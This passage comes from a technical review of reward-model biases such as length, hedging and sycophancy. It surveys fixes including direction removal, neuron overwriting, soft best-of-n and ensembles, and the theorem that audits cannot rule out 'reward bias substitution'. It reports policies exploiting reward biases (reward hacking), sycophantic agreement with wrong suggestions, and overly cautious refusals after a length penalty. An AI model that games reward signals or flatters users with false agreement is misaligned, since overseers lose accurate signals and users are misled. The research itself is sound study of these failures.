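At $\alpha = 1$ this removes the whole component. Applying the final layer to $h'$ gives

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p).$$

The correction subtracts from the score the amount of the feature in the answer, $p \cdot h$, times the points that the final layer gives per unit of it, $w \cdot p$. Suppose the final layer takes off 0.4 points per unit of verbosity, and two solutions measure 5 and 2. Verbosity lowers the wordier solution's score by 1.2 points more than the other's, and the correction removes that difference. If the final layer instead added points for verbosity, the same formula would subtract them.

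The method worked well in the test with padded mathematics solutions. When the correct solution was verbose, the Ai2 model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy with concise solutions barely changed. DeBERTa's accuracy with verbose solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which means it did no better than guessing without its preference for length.

For general requests, the researchers fitted a new direction from 293 AlpacaEval prompts, using the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each. On 512 other prompts, the average size of the within-prompt correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04 across five reward models. With LOESS calibration, it was 0.12. But long answers usually differ from short ones in more than length, so this direction may contain some useful information. With the Ai2 model, answers chosen using the corrected scores were worse on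 AlpacaEval's length-controlled measure than those chosen using the original scores.

Best-of-64 accuracy on school mathematics rose only from 62.1% to 62.8% on average. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models stayed at about 69.4% on average, as expected, since their scores already had almost no correlation with length on these answers.

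The correction for hedging had a larger effect. Hedging the correct answer had lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, but after the correction its effect ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6, depending on the model. This test was easy because the researchers had fitted the direction with the same hedging phrase the test used. On RewardBench 2, where the wording varies, the correction also shifted choices towards answers that GPT-5.1 rated as more uncertain, without lowering average accuracy.

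A correction can preserve a reward model's accuracy but change the scale of its scores. Removing the hedging direction cut one Skywork model's average gap between chosen and rejected answers from 20.2 points to 5.2. In RLHF, this would have roughly the same effect as quadrupling the KL penalty, so a developer would have to adjust the penalty coefficient $\beta$.

Sycophancy was much harder to correct. Fein and colleagues fitted a direction for agreement with the user's suggestion and removed it. On BigBench, wrong suggestions then misled the Llama-based Skywork model on 17.7% of the questions it could answer correctly alone, down from 30.5%. But correct suggestions also helped less often, on 16.0% of the questions it had been getting wrong, down from 35.9%. In mathematics, removing the direction caused wrong suggestions to mislead the Ai2 model more often, and the share of questions on which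 correct suggestions helped fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

This is probably because the activations represent agreement with right and wrong suggestions in much the same way. A linear classifier trained to tell the two kinds of agreement apart scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing a shared direction therefore reduces both.

Fein and colleagues also class model-style sensitivity as resistant to this method. Their evidence here is weaker, because removing one direction reduced a classifier's ability to detect style to between 0.53 and 0.62, about as low as for length.

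### Overwriting individual neurons

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) search the whole network for single neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with an answer's length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text or words shared with the prompt. When the reward model scores an answer, they replace each of these neurons' values with that neuron's median to estimate what the scores would be if all answers had the same amount of each feature.

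Shinoda and colleagues compared this with LOESS calibration on RM-Bench. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the benchmark's easy items, and the wrong answer does in its hard items. A reward model that ignored style should be about equally accurate on both.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-2B | None | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| GRM-2B | Neurons | 86.2% | 47.6% |
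| GRM-2B | LOESS | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX | Neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% |
| FsfairX | LOESS | 59.6% | 80.1% |

Shinoda and colleagues' method hardly raises accuracy on hard items, so most of the bias remains. It also hardly lowers accuracy on easy items, which they consider an advantage. LOESS nearly removed the accuracy gap between easy and hard items for GRM-2B and reversed it for FsfairX.

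The neuron method did better when the team used the corrected scores to label data for DPO. With Llama-3-8B as the policy and GRM-2B as the reward model, the length-controlled win rate rose from 37.5% to 41.9%. With FsfairX as the reward model, it rose from 37.8% to 39.5%, but the correction had barely changed how often FsfairX's labels favoured longer or bolder answers, so this smaller gain may have little to do with reducing bias.

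### Choosing corrections for each dataset

BiasReducer, which Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, changes only the weights of the final layer. In a reward model with a linear final layer, this is mathematically the same as removing a direction from the activations, because the corrected score can also be written as $w' \cdot h + c$ with

$$w' = w - \alpha\,(w \cdot p)\,p.$$

BiasReducer uses a formula of the same form but finds the direction and strength by a different procedure. The developer first lists the features to correct. Liu and colleagues chose length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. An encoder trained on about 54,000 preference pairs then learns one number for each feature. Simple text measures guide the training, as do rewritten answers for most features. The direction for a feature is the covariance between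 its number and the activations.

For each feature, the method chooses the correction strength that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than 2 points. Given a new dataset, it ranks the features by how strongly the scores vary with each one and how much each correction would change the scores, then applies up to four corrections. This step needs the answers and their scores but no preference labels.

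Average accuracy rose by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on the three benchmarks, more than with either kind of added training pair. The 18-point gain is hard to interpret because that benchmark contains only pairs in which people preferred an answer that was shorter and had no more formatting. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. The limit on lost accuracy makes such an extreme correction unlikely, but a milder overcorrection would still raise the score.

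The best-of-n results are more informative because the candidates weren't selected this way. Liu and colleagues used RM-Mistral-7B to choose among the same pools of answers before and after the correction. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the chosen answers' quality out of 10 and judged whether they were unnecessarily verbose.

| Policy | Samples | Quality, before → after | Verbose answers | Average words |
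|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 4.84 → 4.97 | 65% → 55% | 246 → 221 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 4.82 → 4.85 | 64% → 55% | 253 → 220 |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 4.96 → 4.97 | 65% → 59% | 265 → 228 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 4.16 → 4.39 | 70% → 57% | 263 → 225 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 4.54 → 4.58 | 72% → 57% | 263 → 218 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 256 | 4.43 → 4.49 | 74% → 62% | 267 → 225 |

The correction shortened the chosen answers by 10% to 17%, but most of the gains in quality were too small to mean much. Even with the corrected scores, the chosen answers were more verbose at 256 samples than at 16, so some of the bias probably remained.

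Correcting the score improved answer quality in one of two reinforcement learning runs. Training Qwen3-4B with the original scores lengthened its answers from 274 words to 331, while training with the corrected scores lengthened them only to 285 and produced higher rated quality, 4.53 against 4.29. With Llama, quality was the same either way. The corrected scores also led to fewer sycophantic answers, 4 in 100 rather than 8 for Qwen and 3 rather than 11 for Llama. These counts don't contradict Fein and colleagues' result, because Claude counted only unwarranted agreement, so a reward model that now gave lower scores to justified agreement would pass this test too.

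### Selecting less aggressively

A developer who doesn't know which feature is causing trouble can draw fewer samples, or stop always returning the top-scoring answer. Soft best-of-n draws $n$ answers and returns answer $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda r_j}}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ every answer is equally likely to be chosen, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. If three answers score 2, 1 and 0, the top one is chosen 67% of the time at $\lambda = 1$ and 95% at $\lambda = 3$. For very large $n$, the distribution of chosen answers approaches the RLHF optimum with $\beta = 1/\lambda$.

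Khalaf and colleagues propose a way to set $n$ or $\lambda$, called HedgeTune. It needs a pool of answers with both reward-model scores and true-quality scores, which could come from a more expensive judge. HedgeTune converts each reward-model score to a percentile $u$ and looks for the setting at which more selection stops helping. For soft best-of-n with a fixed $n$, that happens when

$$\mathrm{Cov}(v, u) = 0,$$

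where $v$ is true quality and the covariance is over the answers that the system would return. While the covariance is positive, higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so a larger $\lambda$ helps. Their condition for ordinary best-of-n simplifies to $\mathrm{Cov}(v, \log u) = 0$, because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ among the returned answers. If quality has several peaks as $n$ grows, solving this equation can find the wrong one.

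Experiments testing this used very small reward models of 44 million parameters, trained on a larger reward model's preferences. Where true quality rose and then fell, tuning $n$ or $\lambda$ reached the peak. Where the small model's scores conflicted with true quality throughout, the best choice was $\lambda = 0$, which ignores the scores.

Softer selection isn't always better than a smaller $n$. In the earlier example with a penalty for unusual length, true quality peaks at 0.37 under ordinary best-of-$n$ but at 0.23 under soft selection from a very large batch. Soft selection returns answers with a wider range of scores, including some that are far too long, and sampling such a large batch also takes more compute.

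Neither method improves the trade-off if the favoured feature is harmless. In the Gaussian model, selection changes style by $b$ times as much as it improves quality, whatever the number of samples. Drawing fewer samples reduces both in the same proportion, so the developer can reduce the change in style only by accepting worse answers. Limiting selection makes sense when a feature is harmful mainly in large amounts, or when a few bad answers get very high scores.

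### Penalising unfamiliar answers

"Caution", the method of Yu and colleagues, targets those few bad answers. It assumes that the reward model is least reliable on text unlike the policy's usual answers. A small network learns to predict some of the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. On unfamiliar text its predictions are usually worse, so the method subtracts the squared prediction error from the score:

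$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2.$$

Here $T$ is the reward model's features and $P$ is the prediction. Training needs prompts and sampled answers, but no labels.

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on answers to school mathematics questions, then tested it on three benchmarks. The table gives accuracy with 512 samples.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
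|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the most familiar answer worked best, so using the score evidently made the choices worse.

Part of the improvement may come from filtering out badly formatted answers. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer was also missing the required final line. If the penalty mostly removes answers that don't follow the required format, a simple format check might achieve some of the same gain.

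This penalty would largely miss a bias that shows up in ordinary answers. If the policy often writes long, confident answers, they are familiar and incur little penalty, so the reward model can still favour them. The penalty could also reject an answer that differs from the usual ones because it is much better.

The predictor can be too accurate. Larger predictors matched the reward model's features better but gave lower accuracy on GSM8K, probably because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers well.

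### Combining or switching between reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses the average or the lowest score. To see what averaging does, split model $j$'s bias towards a style feature $s$ into a shared part $b$ and an individual part $d_j$:

$$r_j = q + (b + d_j)\,s + \varepsilon_j.$$

The average over $k$ models is

$$\bar r = q + (b + \bar d)\,s + \bar\varepsilon.$$

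If the individual parts are independent and average zero, their combined effect shrinks as $k$ grows, as does the noise, but the shared part doesn't change. With $b = 0.5$ and individual parts that have a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces that standard deviation to about 0.22 but leaves the shared bias at 0.5. Taking the lowest score doesn't remove the shared bias either, because it penalises answers on which the models disagree, and a shared bias doesn't cause disagreement.

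All four newer reward models in Fein and colleagues' tests heavily penalised hedged correct answers, so an ensemble of them would presumably do so too. On general requests, some of the models favoured longer answers and others favoured shorter ones, so these biases might partly cancel in an ensemble.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because their members made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when the members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. This fits later evidence that reward models inherit values from their base models. Using different base models can help with inherited biases, but members that learn from the same annotators will still tend to share those annotators' preferences.

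BayesianRouter, a method from 2025, chooses one reward model for each prompt instead of combining them. It first uses preference data to estimate how reliable each reward model is on different prompts, then updates those estimates while the policy trains. It sometimes selects a reward model whose reliability is uncertain to improve its estimate. This takes less compute than an ensemble because only one reward model scores the answers to each prompt. The method can avoid a bias if some of the reward models lack it and the preference data shows which ones. If annotators share the bias, the router may select the most biased model more often.

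### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What the developer needs | Main cost | Biases it can reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added training pairs | The feature and the right label for each pair, or borrowed answers | Retraining | Features that the new pairs separate from quality |
| Length calibration (LOESS) | A set of scored answers | Very little | Length |
| FiMi-RM | Preference pairs | Retraining | Length |
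| Removing a direction | Examples with and without the feature | Very little | Features that mostly lie along one direction |
| Overwriting neurons | Text measures and a few hundred labelled pairs | A search for the right neurons | Simple style features |
| BiasReducer | A list of features, preference pairs and rewrites | Training a small encoder | Features on the list |
| Smaller $n$ or softer selection | Answers with known quality | Some loss of selection's benefit | Any bias that does its harm at the highest scores |
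| Caution | Ordinary answers from the policy | A second, smaller network | Errors on unfamiliar answers |
| Ensemble | Several different reward models | Scoring every answer several times | Biases that the members don't share |
| Switching | Several reward models and preference data | Training a router | Biases that some of the models lack |

If an editing test has isolated a simple bias such as a penalty for hedging, removing a direction is probably the best first attempt. It takes little compute, works whether the bias raises or lowers the score, and is easy to undo. It requires access to the reward model's activations, so a developer who can see only the scores is limited to methods such as length calibration, smaller batches and ensembles.

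For sycophancy, no edit to the reward model has clearly reduced agreement with wrong suggestions while keeping agreement with right ones. Training pairs that include both kinds of suggestion, labelled using known answers, look more promising because they teach the distinction directly.

Drawing fewer samples doesn't help a router that chooses between language models, because the router relies on average scores. If the reward model favors one language model's style, the developer has to correct that bias directly, for example with a small set of trusted labels.

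## Why a corrected reward model can still fail

Correcting a reward model's response to one feature can make a policy exploit another. For example, a length penalty also discourages hedging, because hedges add words, and current reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that the usual tests miss it. Developers check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of prompts and answers (the audit distribution), but the harm appears in the answers a policy gives after selection or training against the new scores (the policy-induced distribution).

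### An example with length and confidence

Suppose true quality is accuracy, and a reward model's score is

$$r = \text{accuracy} + \text{length} + \text{confidence},$$

with each term measured in standard deviations from the average answer. A developer removes the length term and tests the result on an audit set in which the three features are unrelated. The correction looks like a clear success. The score no longer responds to length, and its response to confidence hasn't changed. It now ranks the more accurate of two answers higher 75% of the time, up from 70%.

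In the policy's own answers, the features are related. Longer answers hedge more, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. Longer answers also contain more of the relevant facts, so length and accuracy have a correlation of 0.3. Confidence and accuracy are unrelated. If all three are normally distributed, RLHF's optimal policy moves each feature's average by its covariance with the score, divided by $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ the averages are:

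| Feature | Trained on the original score | Trained without the length term |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The score rewards confidence equally in both columns. The length term partly offset that reward because it favoured long answers, which contain more hedging. Removing the length term doubles the rise in confidence. It also removes an indirect boost to accuracy, because longer answers tend to be more accurate. The audit set couldn't reveal either effect, because its long answers were no more hedged or accurate than its short ones.

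### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policy optimised on the original score with the policy optimised on the corrected one. They check whether true quality changes and whether the average of any other spurious feature changes. The next table shows the results of applying the same correction to the same score with five different reference policies, again at $\beta = 1$.

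| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

Substitution also covers cases where another spurious feature changes and true quality stays the same. Changes in partly informative features don't count as substitution, because the classification treats those features as relevant to quality.

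One weakness of this scheme is that it counts a change in either direction as a side effect. If shortening a policy's answers also made them less flattering, the result would count as a success with side effects, although most developers would welcome both changes. In the examples that Lamparth and colleagues use in their proof, the other spurious feature becomes less common after the correction. The theorem still holds, because reversing the sign of one correlation, as in the table above, makes the feature more common instead.

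### Why an audit can't guarantee success

The table contains most of the impossibility theorem. It has four premises:

1. A benchmark uses only the answers in the audit set. For each answer it may use the original score, the corrected score, every listed feature and even the true quality.
2. The score, the correction, the audit set and $\beta$ stay the same, and only the reference policy varies.
3. Training reaches the RLHF optimum, which depends on the reference policy.
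4. The features have different correlations in the reference policies' answers than in the audit set.

The first two premises imply that a benchmark gives the same result for every row of the table, because nothing it uses differs between rows, but the other two imply that the outcomes differ. Such a benchmark therefore cannot distinguish between success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection. This limitation applies to ranking accuracy, style-controlled accuracy and any combination of the two. It would also apply to a larger audit set or one that covers more features.

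A test that contains no information about the policy can't determine what will happen to it. The theorem shows that such a test can't guarantee success, but it doesn't show how often the test will mislead a developer. Lamparth and colleagues cite one experiment in which Xueru Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. The models' ranking accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with their performance in best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with their performance in PPO. Audits therefore predict results to a useful degree, at least when reward models differ mainly in how noisy their training labels were. A correction for one bias might change the score in ways that accuracy predicts less well.

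The argument needs the fourth premise. If the audit answers come from the reference policy, a developer who knows $\beta$ can weight each one by $e^{r/\beta}$ and estimate the trained policy's averages without training it, but the estimate quickly becomes unreliable as $\beta$ falls and optimisation gets stronger. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, then 10,000 weighted answers to a prompt give an estimate about as precise as 3,700 unweighted ones at $\beta = 1$ and about 180 at $\beta = 0.5$. At $\beta = 0.2$ the estimate depends almost entirely on the few highest-scoring answers.

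The choice of audit set can also change the correction. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a score that rises with length among typical answers but falls among very short ones. A correction fitted to typical answers removed a length bonus, which lowered true quality and changed another spurious feature. When they fitted the same kind of correction to very short answers, it added a length bonus, and true quality rose.

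### What evidence would be enough

To identify the outcome of a correction, a developer would have to optimise one policy on the original score and another on the corrected score, then compare their average true quality and their averages for every spurious feature. A matching theorem shows that these averages are enough. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, because Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by the same averages.

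They recommend running best-of-n or a short reinforcement learning run with at least two reference policies of different lineages, and recording length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. If quality falls, the developer should try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves on the original score, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed something informative, and changing its strength won't help.

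This standard is hard to meet because it requires a measure of true quality, which is often missing for open-ended requests, and a list of features to check. A developer who checks ten features can conclude only that those ten didn't change. Averages can also hide a change, for instance if half of a policy's answers become more confident and the other half less confident.

### A length penalty that made a policy less accurate

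To see whether substitution happens in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general requests from UltraFeedback. The Llama-based Skywork model supplied the scores, and the researchers subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}(y)}{100}.$$

They tried $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each, and trained every policy for 600 steps. At $\lambda = 8$, a response loses 8 points for an extra 100 tokens. They then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers. For each TriviaQA answer, the policy also output a probability that the answer was correct.

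| Measure | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
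| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended. At $\lambda = 8$ it also made the policy more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA, while MMLU accuracy stayed the same. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have seen no problem. The runs without a penalty kept the original confidence and accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty, not ordinary RLHF, caused the damage. Sycophancy did not change significantly. At $\lambda = 4$, most of the changes were within the margin of error.

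The size of the damage is uncertain because, with four seeds, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 0.29 to 0.52. Training cut answers off at 256 tokens, which limited how much the policy could lengthen them even without a penalty.

It is also less clear that confidence explains the loss of accuracy. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but 0.15 of that increase came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. The penalty may have damaged the policy's recall of facts more directly. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward model's scores favoured confidence in the trained policy's answers, or whether the policy refused more questions. One way to test their explanation would be to penalise confidence along with length and see whether accuracy recovers.

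The experiment covers one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication. The closest earlier result that Lamparth and colleagues cite is from Miao and colleagues, who used the same kind of length penalty with a different reward model on three policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The policies' win rates still fell late in training, and the remaining problem was overly cautious refusals. Miao and colleagues showed these refusals only through examples and didn't compare them with those of a policy trained without the penalty. If that finding holds up, a length penalty can make a policy too cautious in one set-up and too confident in another, so checking only for overconfidence wouldn't be enough.

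### Length calibration on the wrong comparison

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested LOESS calibration, which subtracts the typical score for an answer's length. They had each of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested choose among 64 answers per prompt. On AlpacaEval requests, the average size of the correlation between score and length, pooled over prompts, fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so by that measure the method almost eliminated length bias.

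Best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, however, and the within-prompt correlations were much less encouraging.

| Reward model | General requests, before | General requests, after | School mathematics, before | School mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.297 | +0.015 |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | +0.030 | +0.146 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.022 | +0.112 |
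| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | +0.134 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | +0.074 |

All four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers on general requests and longer ones on school mathematics. Their preference for longer mathematics answers was stronger than any length preference they had shown before.

A length correction fitted to answers from many prompts can fail, probably because average lengths and scores differ between prompts. Suppose that prompts whose answers are 100 words longer on average also receive scores 1 point higher on average, but that an extra 100 words adds only 0.1 points among answers to the same prompt. If nine-tenths of the variance in length is between prompts, a line fitted to the pooled data rises by 0.91 points per 100 words. Subtracting it leaves a penalty of 0.81 points per 100 words among answers to the same prompt.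 In mathematics, the correction probably favors longer answers instead, because harder problems need longer solutions and may get lower scores.

Calibration mostly had small effects on the chosen answers. In length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval, answers chosen with the calibrated scores beat answers chosen with the original scores between 48.2% and 51.2% of the time. This win rate was significantly below 50% for two reward models and significantly above 50% for two others. The largest loss was in mathematics, where the Ai2 model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The researchers used the same calibration strength for every reward model, so tuning it for each one might have helped.

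This is a convincing criticism of pooled correlations, but it isn't evidence of substitution, because length was the only feature the researchers measured. An audit that calculated the correlation within prompts would also have caught the problem, and it would have required no training. A developer could probably fix much of it by subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the curve.

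### Length and sycophancy

A length penalty could also affect sycophancy if agreeing with users takes fewer words than disagreeing with them. Lamparth and colleagues checked for this difference in a dataset from Cheng and colleagues. The dataset contains responses from eight language models to people who described a personal conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Among 14,375 responses, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average than those that didn't (95% interval 109 to 140), after controlling for the model and the prompt.

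The result depends on how sycophancy is measured. When the researchers used each model's separate one-word verdict on who was at fault, the difference in length was only 15 characters and not statistically significant. The endorsement label is probably more relevant, because it describes the response whose length they measured, but it is a language model's judgement. The link between shorter responses and sycophancy also doesn't show that shortening responses would make them more sycophantic, and the length penalty in the GRPO experiment didn't clearly do so. Responses can also be both long and sycophantic. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Beigi and colleagues in which training a policy to exploit either sycophancy or verbosity increased the other.

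### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on reducing biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough evidence to establish success by their standard. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the re-test of LOESS calibration and activation projection. Another twelve reported better results from the optimised policy but didn't track enough other features to rule out side effects or substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't measure or isolate the correction's effect on the policy's true quality.

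None of the 30 works measured confidence in the optimised policy's answers, which is a serious gap given the GRPO result. Five failures out of 30 isn't a failure rate, because the works used different tests and most didn't check for side effects. Some of the twelve corrections with better results may have worked as intended. Srivastava and colleagues were among the few to track another behaviour, and their corrected reward model increased refusals of harmless requests by only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

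### Correcting several features at once

Correcting more than one feature can still produce a less accurate policy than making no correction. In the example with length and confidence, removing both terms leaves a score that measures only accuracy. At $\beta = 1$, the trained policy's average confidence then stays at its original value, but its accuracy is 1.0, compared with 1.3 under the uncorrected score.

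This comparison puts the corrected score at a slight disadvantage, because removing terms makes the scores vary less and so the same $\beta$ allows less optimisation. If the developer lowers $\beta$ until the KL divergence matches that of the original policy, accuracy rises to 1.61 with both terms removed and reaches 1.14 with only the length term removed. Correcting one of two biases can therefore be worse than correcting neither, even when correcting both would be best.

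Some methods already target several biases. *BiasReducer*, by Liu and colleagues, can edit several features at once. Its tests come closer than most to the proposed standard because they covered verbosity, sycophancy and rated quality in the policies' own answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2026) also targets several biases, including ones that a simple linear correlation would miss. Lamparth and colleagues include it among the thirteen works whose outcome they couldn't determine.

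The theorem still applies to both approaches, because a policy can exploit a feature that nobody listed. Automated searches for biases can suggest features to add, but a feature that raises scores in an audit may never become common in a trained policy's answers, so the developer still has to optimise a policy and examine its answers.
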